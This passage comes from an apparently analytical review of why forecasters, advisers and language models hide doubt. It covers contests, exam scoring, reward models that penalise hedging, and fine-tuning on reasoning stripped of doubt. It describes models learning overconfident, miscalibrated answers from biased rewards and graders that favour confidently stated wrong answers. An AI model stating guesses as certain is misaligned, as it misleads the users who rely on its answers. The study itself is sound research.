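The incentive to hide doubt is strongest for someone who knows nothing. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) analyse a contest on a single event between an informed forecaster, who knows that its chance is (say) 10%, and an uninformed one, whose honest forecast is 50%. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports 0%. The uninformed forecaster who reports 50% then wins only when the event happens, which is 10% of the time, but would win 30% of the time by tossing a coin to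 choose between 0% and 100%. A forecaster with no information therefore does best by guessing and presenting the guess as certainty.

But Monroe and colleagues also found a case where a contest rewards a forecaster for reporting more doubt than they have. Suppose a forecaster predicts many independent events, knows that each call is 90% likely to be right, and competes with rivals who always say 50%. The rivals' penalty is 0.25 per event. The penalty for reporting 90% is 0.01 when the call is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the forecaster loses the contest if more than 30% of the calls are wrong. Reporting 70% changes the penalties to 0.09 and 0.49, which raises that limit to 40%. The forecaster gives up some expected score for a better chance of winning. The gain is tiny here, since with 32 events the honest forecaster would already win more than 999 times in 1,000, but it refutes the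 common assumption that honesty always becomes the best policy when a contest has enough events. Reports stay close to beliefs in another case, where two contestants each have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine a contest's winner, no formula for choosing that winner can make honesty strictly best in every situation. Suppose the only event is whether it rains. A given report must then win only if it rains, only if it stays dry, in both cases or in neither. There are infinitely many possible reports but only four such patterns, so some different reports must win in the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by giving another. The same argument holds for any finite number of events.

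Their remedy is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\bigl(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\bigr),$$

where the score is one minus the squared error. Ann can't affect Ben's score, so she does best by maximising her own expected score, which means reporting 80%. By her beliefs this gives her a 50.5% chance of the prize, and reporting 95% gives 49.4%. The price of honesty is that a single lottery barely favours the better forecaster. Over many independent events, the organisers can hold one lottery per event and award the prize to whoever wins most of them, and the chance of picking the best forecaster then approaches certainty.

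### Reputation

Most professional forecasters never enter a formal contest, but they do need clients to think well of them. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this need can have the opposite effect from a contest, leading them to tone down their forecasts rather than exaggerate them.

In their model, everyone starts from a shared expectation $\mu$ of some quantity, such as economic growth, and each forecaster also has a private signal $s$. If the shared expectation has precision $\nu$ and the signal has precision $\tau$ (precision being one over the variance), the honest forecast is

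$$\mu + w(s-\mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}.$$

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, an analyst's own research points to 4%, and the two estimates are equally precise. The weight $w$ is then one half, and the honest forecast is 3%.

Clients who believe the forecast is honest can infer from 3% that the signal was 4%. They will later judge the analyst's talent by how close that signal was to the truth. But the analyst expects growth of about 3%, so a signal of 4% will probably look like a mistake. The analyst would do better to appear to have had a signal of 3%, for which the honest forecast is 2.5%. In general, the analyst gives the signal a weight of $w^2$ instead of $w$, which moves the forecast closer to what everybody already thought.

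Clients who understand this will no longer take the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that there is then no equilibrium in which forecasters reveal everything they know. In the simplest informative equilibrium, forecasters send only two messages, "high" and "low". If the standard deviation of the shared expectation is one percentage point, these amount to forecasts of about 2.6% and 1.4%. An analyst whose signal was 4% and one whose signal was 2.1% both send "high". The forecasts aren't biased on average, but they no longer convey the finer differences between signals.

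The same paper models a contest among a very large number of forecasters. Most forecasts cluster near 2%, so a winner there shares the prize with many others, which gives forecasters a reason to move further from 2%. In equilibrium, the weight on the private signal rises from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the analyst with the 4% signal forecasts 3.24%. The same signal can therefore lead to a published forecast of 2.5%, 3% or 3.24%, depending on what the forecaster is rewarded for.

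The cautious result also assumes that forecasters know no more about their own talent than their clients do. Talented forecasters have better private information, so their predictions stray further from the consensus. Those who know they are talented can signal it by straying further still, and concern for reputation then encourages exaggeration as well.

Most studies of real forecasts suggest that forecasters exaggerate. If a forecast is honest, its error should not be predictable from the forecast itself, but Ottaviani and Sørensen report that high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, including in stock analysts' predictions of company earnings. Critics of the statistics point out that a surprise such as a sudden recession makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so a thousand forecasts may contain far fewer than a thousand independent errors. Later studies that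 allowed for this still found strong exaggeration.

It is less clear why forecasters exaggerate. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested the idea that weaker forecasters imitate able ones. If they did, their forecasts should lean in directions typical of the most accurate forecasters. Instead, they leaned in directions typical of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their strategic models and considered the data more consistent with psychological explanations, under which forecasters believe what they publish. If that is right, some professionals who seem to be hiding that they are guessing are simply overconfident. The test counts only against these models of imitation, not the later contest model.

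Published forecasts alone can't settle the matter, because the two explanations differ in what forecasters privately believe. Anonymous surveys may not help either. According to an analysis that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, forecasters in one long-running anonymous survey faced much the same incentives as those who gave their names. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) found that most economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel could not beat a random walk, which is roughly the assumption that tomorrow's rate will equal today's. Each of them still published a number, and readers can't tell from a number alone whether it rests on knowledge.

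Laboratory experiments can control what information people have. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied reporters who wanted to seem well informed, and varied how uncertain the outcome was. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, because the shared expectation was weaker and gave them less of a consensus to repeat in place of their own information.

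### Advisers and witnesses

Clients often choose an adviser before they can check the advice, so they must judge partly by tone. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied a small market like this. Participants earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs and could buy advice from one of several advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and advisers expressed more confidence over the rounds. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but not enough to cancel the advantage of sounding sure. Confidence did not escalate when there was only one adviser and participants chose whether to buy, so competition seems to have driven the increase.

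In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities, and the other gave more extreme ones that the adviser's record did not justify. Participants tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic is sensible where confident people do know more, but it fails when advisers learn that sounding confident attracts clients.

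The preference for confident speakers can reverse once errors are exposed. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. At first, participants found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a minor detail. After learning that both witnesses had got that detail wrong, they found the doubtful witness more credible, whose confidence had better matched the accuracy of the testimony.

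The buyers in these studies may also have disliked advisers who sounded unsure of themselves, rather than uncertain advice itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies with 4,806 participants, who predicted uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice.

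An adviser can avoid most of the social penalty for doubt, without giving up calibration, by stating a probability instead of saying they are unsure. "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" and "The home team has a 60% chance of winning" may reflect the same belief, but only the first sounds like a weakness in the adviser. On this evidence, people object only to the first, so a curator who deletes every expression of uncertainty because people dislike hedging also removes sentences they don't mind. However, these studies asked about events that nobody could know in advance. People may be less forgiving when an adviser gives a 60% chance that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, since they could reasonably expect the adviser to know.

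### Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers

A multiple-choice answer sheet has no room for "I think". A candidate can answer or leave a blank, so every guess is a hidden one. Examiners have long tried to correct for this with formula scoring, which deducts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. With $k$ options per question, the usual deduction is $1/(k-1)$. A blind guess then earns, on average,

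$$\frac{1}{k} - \frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1} = 0,$$

the same as a blank. Until 2016, the SAT, an American college admission test, used this rule and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options.

A candidate who knows the answers to 60 of 100 five-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 40 will get about 8 guesses right and 32 wrong. Counting right answers gives a score of 68, and the formula gives 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number the candidate knew.

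Candidates usually have some partial knowledge, though. Someone who can rule out one of the five options has a 25% chance of guessing right, and an expected gain of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points. If the choice is down to two options, the expected gain is 0.375. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, conclude that for a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score, answering is never worse than leaving a blank and is often better. Yet the instructions for exams with formula scoring typically discourage guessing, so candidates with partial knowledge who follow them can expect lower scores than if they had guessed.

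People who misjudge their own knowledge can lose a lot of points. Suppose a candidate leaves 20 questions blank because the answers feel like pure guesses, but would have got 40% of them right. Each blank loses the candidate 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25 points on average, or 5 points in all. Two candidates who know the same amount can get different scores because one is bolder or better at judging a hunch. For such reasons, Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, so that everyone should answer every question and attitudes to risk matter less.

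This is the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues recommend for language models, although the arithmetic is the same. For a question with $k$ options, the traditional exam deduction corresponds to a confidence threshold of $t = 1/k$ in their scheme, or 20% with five options, so it does little more than remove the reward for blind guessing. To discourage answers with only a 40% chance of being right, an examiner would have to deduct more than two thirds of a point for each wrong answer.

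The two recommendations differ mainly because they serve different purposes. An exam is meant to rank candidates by knowledge, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Someone who asks a language model about a drug dose may act on a wrong answer, so it matters whether the model guesses or declines. But the warning about boldness also applies to models, because scores depend on willingness to answer as well as knowledge when errors are penalised. A model that underestimates its own accuracy will leave blank some questions it could have answered correctly.

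### How far the comparison with models goes

Ann reports 95% because she has worked out that doing so benefits her. A model in supervised fine-tuning only imitates the samples that the curator kept. Similarly, a trainee who learned to forecast by copying the Weather Channel's eight-day forecasts would rarely say 50%, without knowing that anyone had a reason to avoid it.

The closest human counterpart to discarding tentative answers is selecting among people whose behaviour stays the same. Suppose some advisers hedge and others never do, and clients drop all those who hedge. The remaining advisers will all sound sure, though none of them has changed how they speak. Newcomers who learn from them will learn to sound sure too. Whether the newcomers also become more certain depends on what else they can learn from the examples, and studies of strategic forecasters are little help in answering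 that question.

Reinforcement learning is a closer parallel to the contests and advice markets, because it rewards the model's own answers. A model trained this way can learn the exaggeration that Ann chose, without intending to deceive. The details of the reward matter as much for models as for people. Checking answers against known ones resembles the exam, while a judge who compares two answers without knowing the truth is more like a client choosing between advisers by tone. With such a judge, the correction that Tenney and colleagues observed, in which a confident witness loses more credibility when an error is exposed, may never come.

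People also keep a private estimate that they can use elsewhere. Ann can report a 100% chance of rain to win a contest and still use her private estimate of 80% to decide whether to take an umbrella. A model's nearest equivalents are its token probabilities and repeated samples, but these come from the same network that training has altered. The human evidence doesn't guarantee that they will stay the same when the model's wording changes.

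## Human raters and reward models that mark down hedged answers

People, reward models and judging models may all rate a language model's answers lower for hedging. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that chat models sounded so sure because of preference training.

### Tracing the lost hedges

"Relying on the Unreliable" tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. When the prompt didn't ask for a marker of certainty or doubt, only 5% of answers contained one. Across 48 other prompts, most of which did ask, 20% of answers contained an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the hedges were some indication of which answers were wrong.

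Zhou and colleagues then compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first two hedged more often than they emphasised, and the third did the opposite. The Llama 2 chat models mostly differed from their base versions in the same way, although the smallest still hedged more than it emphasised. This suggests that preference training may have caused the shift, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because released models can differ in other ways too.

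Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Each response consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's" and did not name a city. They also showed such openings to 25 people, who chose between relying on the answer and looking it up.

| Opening of the answer | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
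|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

Human raters scored plain and emphatic openings almost the same, but the reward model scored plain ones far higher. Training a language model on the reward model's scores would therefore remove emphasis as well as hedges.

The difference is much smaller in the preference data behind this reward model. In four datasets, one of them synthetic, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphasis was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones.

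Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but the counts don't control for whether the texts were correct. If hedged texts contain more mistakes, as hedged answers did in the test of nine models, a rater who judged only correctness would also reject them more often.

### From a small gap to a large one

Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a rater will choose. If $R_c$ and $R_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, training minimises the average of

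$$-\ln \sigma(R_c - R_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

One way to read the 9% gap is that plain texts win 54.5% of comparisons with hedged ones. A reward model that reproduced this preference would score plain texts higher by ln(54.5/45.5), or about 0.18. The OpenAssistant model scores plain openings 5.89 higher than hedged ones, which corresponds to plain openings winning 99.7% of the time.

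The discrepancy has several possible explanations. The reward model's scores may be erratic for an opening with no answer after it, because such openings are unlike the texts it was trained on. Hedges in real texts may also come with things raters like, such as careful explanation, which could hide a stronger dislike of the hedge itself. Only about one text in twenty contained a hedge, so the reward model also had few examples to learn from. Zhou and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other.

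Even a reward model that learned the small gap correctly could nearly eliminate hedges. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

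where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If two responses give the same answer and differ only in that one hedges, a reward gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of the hedged version by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$.

If a model hedges a particular answer half the time and $\Delta$ is 0.18, the best policy with $\beta = 0.1$ hedges that answer 14% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value Lamparth and colleagues use in an experiment, it hedges about once in 8,000 responses. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a weak preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. The model still gives Nouakchott and Nouadhibou in the same proportions, as it would after a filter that drops hedges regardless of the answer, so the result is hidden guessing.

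### How people treat the answers that remain

Zhou and colleagues also ran a game in which people could learn from experience how much to trust the imaginary AI agent. Over 50 rounds, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 new participants.

In one version, the agent gave five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds, then matched its wording to its accuracy for the next 30. Participants made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones. In another version, the agent hedged on five right answers instead. Participants scored only 66% in the early rounds but 98% in the later ones, as good as in a game with no misleading wording. False certainty therefore lowered early scores less than needless hedging did, but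 its effect lasted through the later rounds.

The emphatic errors also made hedges less effective as warnings. Participants who had seen these errors relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the control setting, even though every hedged answer in their version of the game was wrong. The groups were small, and the analysis excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. The game also worded its errors emphatically, whereas a model that has stopped hedging would usually state its errors plainly. The damage may be similar, because people relied about equally on answers with emphatic and plain openings.

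The same wording can convey different levels of certainty in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in five languages, using phrases to mark their certainty. Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese, while emphatic phrases made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. The models seem to have learned real differences between the languages, since Japanese speakers routinely hedge more.

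They then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair, and had them play a trivia game in both languages. Participants relied on emphatic answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges did little to protect them.

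Rathi and colleagues estimate the overall danger by multiplying how often emphatic answers are wrong by how often people rely on them. The product is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the smallest Llama model. The estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia. But the differences between languages matter when filtering multilingual data. A list of hedges translated from English into Japanese would probably discard far more answers than the English list does, including many that hedged only out of convention.

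Public chatbots have often given people few verbal signs of uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### Reward models in 2026

Reward models have improved a great deal since the OpenAssistant one, but most of the newer ones penalise hedges more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four recent ones, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard leaderboard. They used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer in two ways, "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Because the content stays the same, any difference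 in score comes from the wording. The counts of chosen and rejected texts could not separate the effect of wording from that of content.

Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the older OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean the OpenAssistant model penalizes hedging less, because its accuracy was lower to begin with. On one set of school mathematics problems, it picked right answers over wrong ones no better than chance even without hedges.

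On multiple-choice math questions, the leaderboard model preferred a hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A curator who used it to choose between such answers would usually keep the wrong one, and would have no reason to suspect the error from the scores.

A grader should at least prefer a wrong answer that admits doubt to one that doesn't. On MMLU, the leaderboard model did so only 2.4% of the time. With a reward like this, a plain statement scores higher than a hedged one at almost any level of confidence. The main exception among the five reward models was one from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on one of the four datasets.

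Fein and colleagues correct the bias without retraining. A reward model first turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and then computes the score from it. They average the hidden states for hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers stated plainly, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. Before computing the score, they remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along that direction:

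$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

After the correction, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than four points in every model and raised it slightly in two. The scores also depended more on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, the leaderboard model had scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% on those it got wrong. Removing the hedging direction lowered these figures to 65% and 34%. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

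The same method worked less reliably on explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and measured how well the label a reward model scored highest correlated with its ability to identify that answer. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leaderboard model, apparently because the directions held real information as well as bias. Removing them at half strength left the leaderboard model's correlation at 0.35. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it remains unknown how much hedging would return.

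### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

An earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), did test its correction in the trained model. The researchers appended random confidence scores to responses, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. Given two copies of the same response, reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, even if human raters had rejected the response.

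Their first remedy, PPO-M, gives the reward model further training on four versions of each pair: the chosen response with high and with low confidence, and the rejected response with each. If $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and "hi" and "lo" mark the confidence attached, training minimises the average of

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,\text{hi}) - R(y_c,\text{lo})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,\text{lo}) - R(y_r,\text{hi})\bigr).$$

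The first term favours high confidence in good responses, and the second favours low confidence in bad ones.

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during reinforcement learning. It strips out the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and scores the bare response as $\hat r$. It then compares this score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

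$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 2. A response that scores 3 before the adjustment for confidence receives 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. A response that scores 1 receives 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%. The model therefore loses less on a poor answer when it states low confidence, which is not the case with the uncorrected reward models.

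PPO-C isn't a proper scoring rule, though. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model maximizes its reward by stating 100% when the response's expected score is above average and 0% when it is below, even if its actual confidence is 70%. Both methods also judge responses by preferences or the reward model's own scores instead of known answers, so a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly still gets a higher reward when the language model states it confidently.

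Even so, both methods lowered calibration error in tests on two language models and six datasets. On school mathematics, PPO-M reduced the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues measured the confidence scores that models gave on request, so a model could improve on that measure and still write its ordinary answers without hedging.

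### What a penalty on length did to calibration

A reward can also affect a model's confidence when its designer is trying to change something else. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been through post-training, with the same Skywork reward model that led the leaderboard. To discourage long responses, they deducted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four times at each of three values of $\lambda$, then asked the models trivia questions and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right.

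| Penalty per 100 tokens ($\lambda$) | Average length in tokens | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 0.41 | 0.65 |

The heavier penalty made the models much worse calibrated, while their accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from extra wrong answers and 4 from higher stated confidence. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

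Lamparth and colleagues suggest that lost hedges explain the result. Hedges make responses longer, and at $\lambda = 8$ a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, on top of any penalty the reward model already applies. But this is conjecture, because they did not count hedges in the responses or test whether confidence had come to matter more to the reward. Losing a phrase such as "I think" also wouldn't by itself make an answer wrong, so lost hedges explain little of the fall in accuracy.

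The runs without a length penalty count more against the idea that biased rewards make models overconfident. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model's accuracy fell by 27 points when the right answer was hedged, yet training a model against it left stated confidence and calibration about the same. But the training lasted only 600 steps, and the starting model may already have lost most of its hedges. Hedges can also disappear from ordinary answers while stated percentages stay the same, and this experiment wouldn't have detected that change.

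### Raters who reward hedging

Some raters favour hedged answers instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model over-hedged partly because they had told their labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model had learned to score hedged outputs highly. They supported this with hand-picked examples and gave no counts.

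A recent study of models that describe images, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026), has firmer evidence. The researchers took 96 responses from a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered responses higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of a little over 2. Because the two changes were made together, the test can't show how much of the gain was due to hedging.

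Liang and colleagues then looked at a large dataset in which language models had judged pairs of image descriptions. The preferred descriptions contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The researchers trained LLaVA on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The trained model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and "seems to be" became about four times as common.

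The direction of the effect therefore depends on the rater, and probably on what they are judging. The people who marked answers right or wrong in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* paid almost no attention to hedges, while InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to favour them. The judges of image descriptions looked for invented details and flagged more than half of the original responses. If the picture contains no dog, "There appears to be a dog" is a milder error than "There is a dog", so hedging can reduce the penalty. A reward model scoring short factual answers may treat the same hedge as a flaw.

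A rater who likes hedges doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Liang and colleagues inserted hedges without regard to whether a claim was true, and the judges' scores still rose on average. A model trained on such preferences could learn to write "appears to be" about everything, which would be no more informative than never writing it. Before filtering, a curator can check for a bias for or against hedges by scoring the same answers with and without a hedge, separately for right and wrong answers. The scorer is suitable only if hedging lowers the scores of right answers and raises the scores of wrong ones.

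## Fine-tuning on reasoning from which doubt has been removed

When a language model expresses doubt in its reasoning, that doubt affects what it writes next, because the model chooses each word based on all the words before it. Removing such doubts from training data could therefore change which answers a model reaches as well as how sure it sounds. In two papers published in March 2026, Jeonghye Kim, Xufang Luo and colleagues tested this by training models on correct reasoning that contained little or no doubt. They mainly measured accuracy, but a few other studies have measured confidence in similar conditions.

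### Correct traces written without doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues gave five open models mathematics problems with the instruction "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps." They fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own responses that reached the right answer, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems.

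| Model | Score before | Score after | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24 → 13 |

Every score fell, even though every training example ended in a correct answer. The smaller drops could easily be noise. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of related training methods, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that scores on a contest this small can differ by as much as 15 points between two runs of the same model.

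The size of the largest drop depends on the baseline. Before fine-tuning, the 32B model scored 50%, 70% or 80%, depending on the settings that control how randomly it picks words, and the table uses the best of the three. In another fine-tuning experiment in the same paper, the fine-tuned models always ran with the settings that gave this model 50%. If the same was true here, the drop with the same settings is from 15 problems solved to 13.

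The three Qwen models rarely expressed doubt in the first place. Among 4,800 responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, GPT-5 as judge found only 22 in which the model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. The instruction can't have removed much doubt from this model's traces, yet its score fell from five problems to one. Some of the loss therefore probably had another cause, perhaps fine-tuning itself or the choice of problems, since a model can only supply correct traces for problems it can solve while obeying the instruction. A control group trained on 800 ordinary traces would have helped to settle this, and the second paper includes a control group of this kind.

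### How a written doubt can help

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content in a reasoning trace. Most of it carries out steps, such as substituting a value or simplifying an expression. The rest is epistemic verbalization, which comments on how the work is going. A model that only carries out steps can notice a mistake when it produces something impossible, such as a negative length. But many mistakes produce nothing impossible. For example, if the model misreads a condition early on and every later step follows correctly from the misreading, nothing prompts it to go back.

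In the ordinary models tested, fewer than 1% of responses contained a successful self-correction, and nearly all of those followed a visible contradiction. In four models trained for long reasoning, 22% to 35% of the successful corrections began with a doubt rather than a visible error.

The paper also offers a proof that occasional doubts are enough. Let $H_0$ be the entropy of the model's beliefs about the answer at the start, which measures how spread out they are. Suppose that each written doubt lowers the entropy by at least $\delta$ as long as it is above some level $\eta$, and that at every such step the model writes a doubt with probability at least $\rho$. The expected number of steps before the entropy falls to $\eta$ is then at most

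$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

With $H_0 = 2$ bits, $\eta = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and doubts at 5% of steps, the limit is 360 steps. If doubts occur at only 1% of steps, the limit rises to 1,800.

The proof assumes the most important point, that doubts reduce uncertainty. It also defines entropy by the model's own beliefs, so a model that has become certain of a wrong answer counts as having converged. The paper overstates its case when it says unwritten uncertainty cannot influence later words, since a language model's later computations can draw on its internal activations at earlier positions. The argument is better read as a hypothesis about why doubt might help. Kim and colleagues expect doubt to matter less for models that can run code or look things up, because an unexpected result from outside the model can expose a hidden error.

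Their experiment with inserted doubts is better evidence. They took failed traces from two Qwen3 base models, cut each one off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through, inserted a short phrase and let the model continue. Some phrases were instructions to check the work, but others only expressed doubt, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." None of them identified the error. About 15% of the failed traces then reached the right answer. Some traces also recovered without an added phrase, but almost never when cut at the 90% mark, where the phrases still helped.

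The test used only failed traces, so it does not show how often the same phrase would make a model abandon a right answer. If a model gets half its problems right, recovering 15% of its failures would raise its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the phrase would help overall if it spoiled fewer than 15% of the right answers. If a model gets 80% right, the phrase would have to spoil fewer than 4% of the right answers to help overall.

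Unprompted doubts are usually misplaced. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 check 80 responses from each of the four reasoning models to see whether the reasoning had gone wrong at the point of doubt. It had in 24.4% of cases on average, ranging from 16% to 37% across the models. But a model may still benefit from checking its reasoning, so a curator who discards doubts because they are mostly unfounded could harm the model.

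However, doubt words are more common when a problem is harder for the model. On the AIME, the 1.5B model in the DeepSeek family wrote "Wait" 75% more often than the 14B model, and all the models in the family wrote more doubt words on hard contests than on easy ones. Discarding traces because they contain doubt words would therefore remove mostly hard problems.

Banning doubt words from a model's output has a milder effect than fine-tuning on reasoning without them. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine such words in the output of two DeepSeek models, performance fell by around 10%. The models still expressed some doubt with phrases such as "hold on" and "it's possible that". Models can also be taught to express doubt with few examples. Fine-tuning on 800 traces full of doubt, which contained "Wait" 77 times on average, raised the AIME scores of three Qwen models by up to 2.6 times. But the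 same data made several other models much worse. Before training, these models had given words such as "Wait" very low probabilities, so they may have copied the words without learning how to use them.

### Traces written with the solution in view

In the second paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed doubt by giving the model information instead of an instruction. They chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then had the model answer these problems with varying amounts of help and counted how many times it used any of ten words that often mark doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

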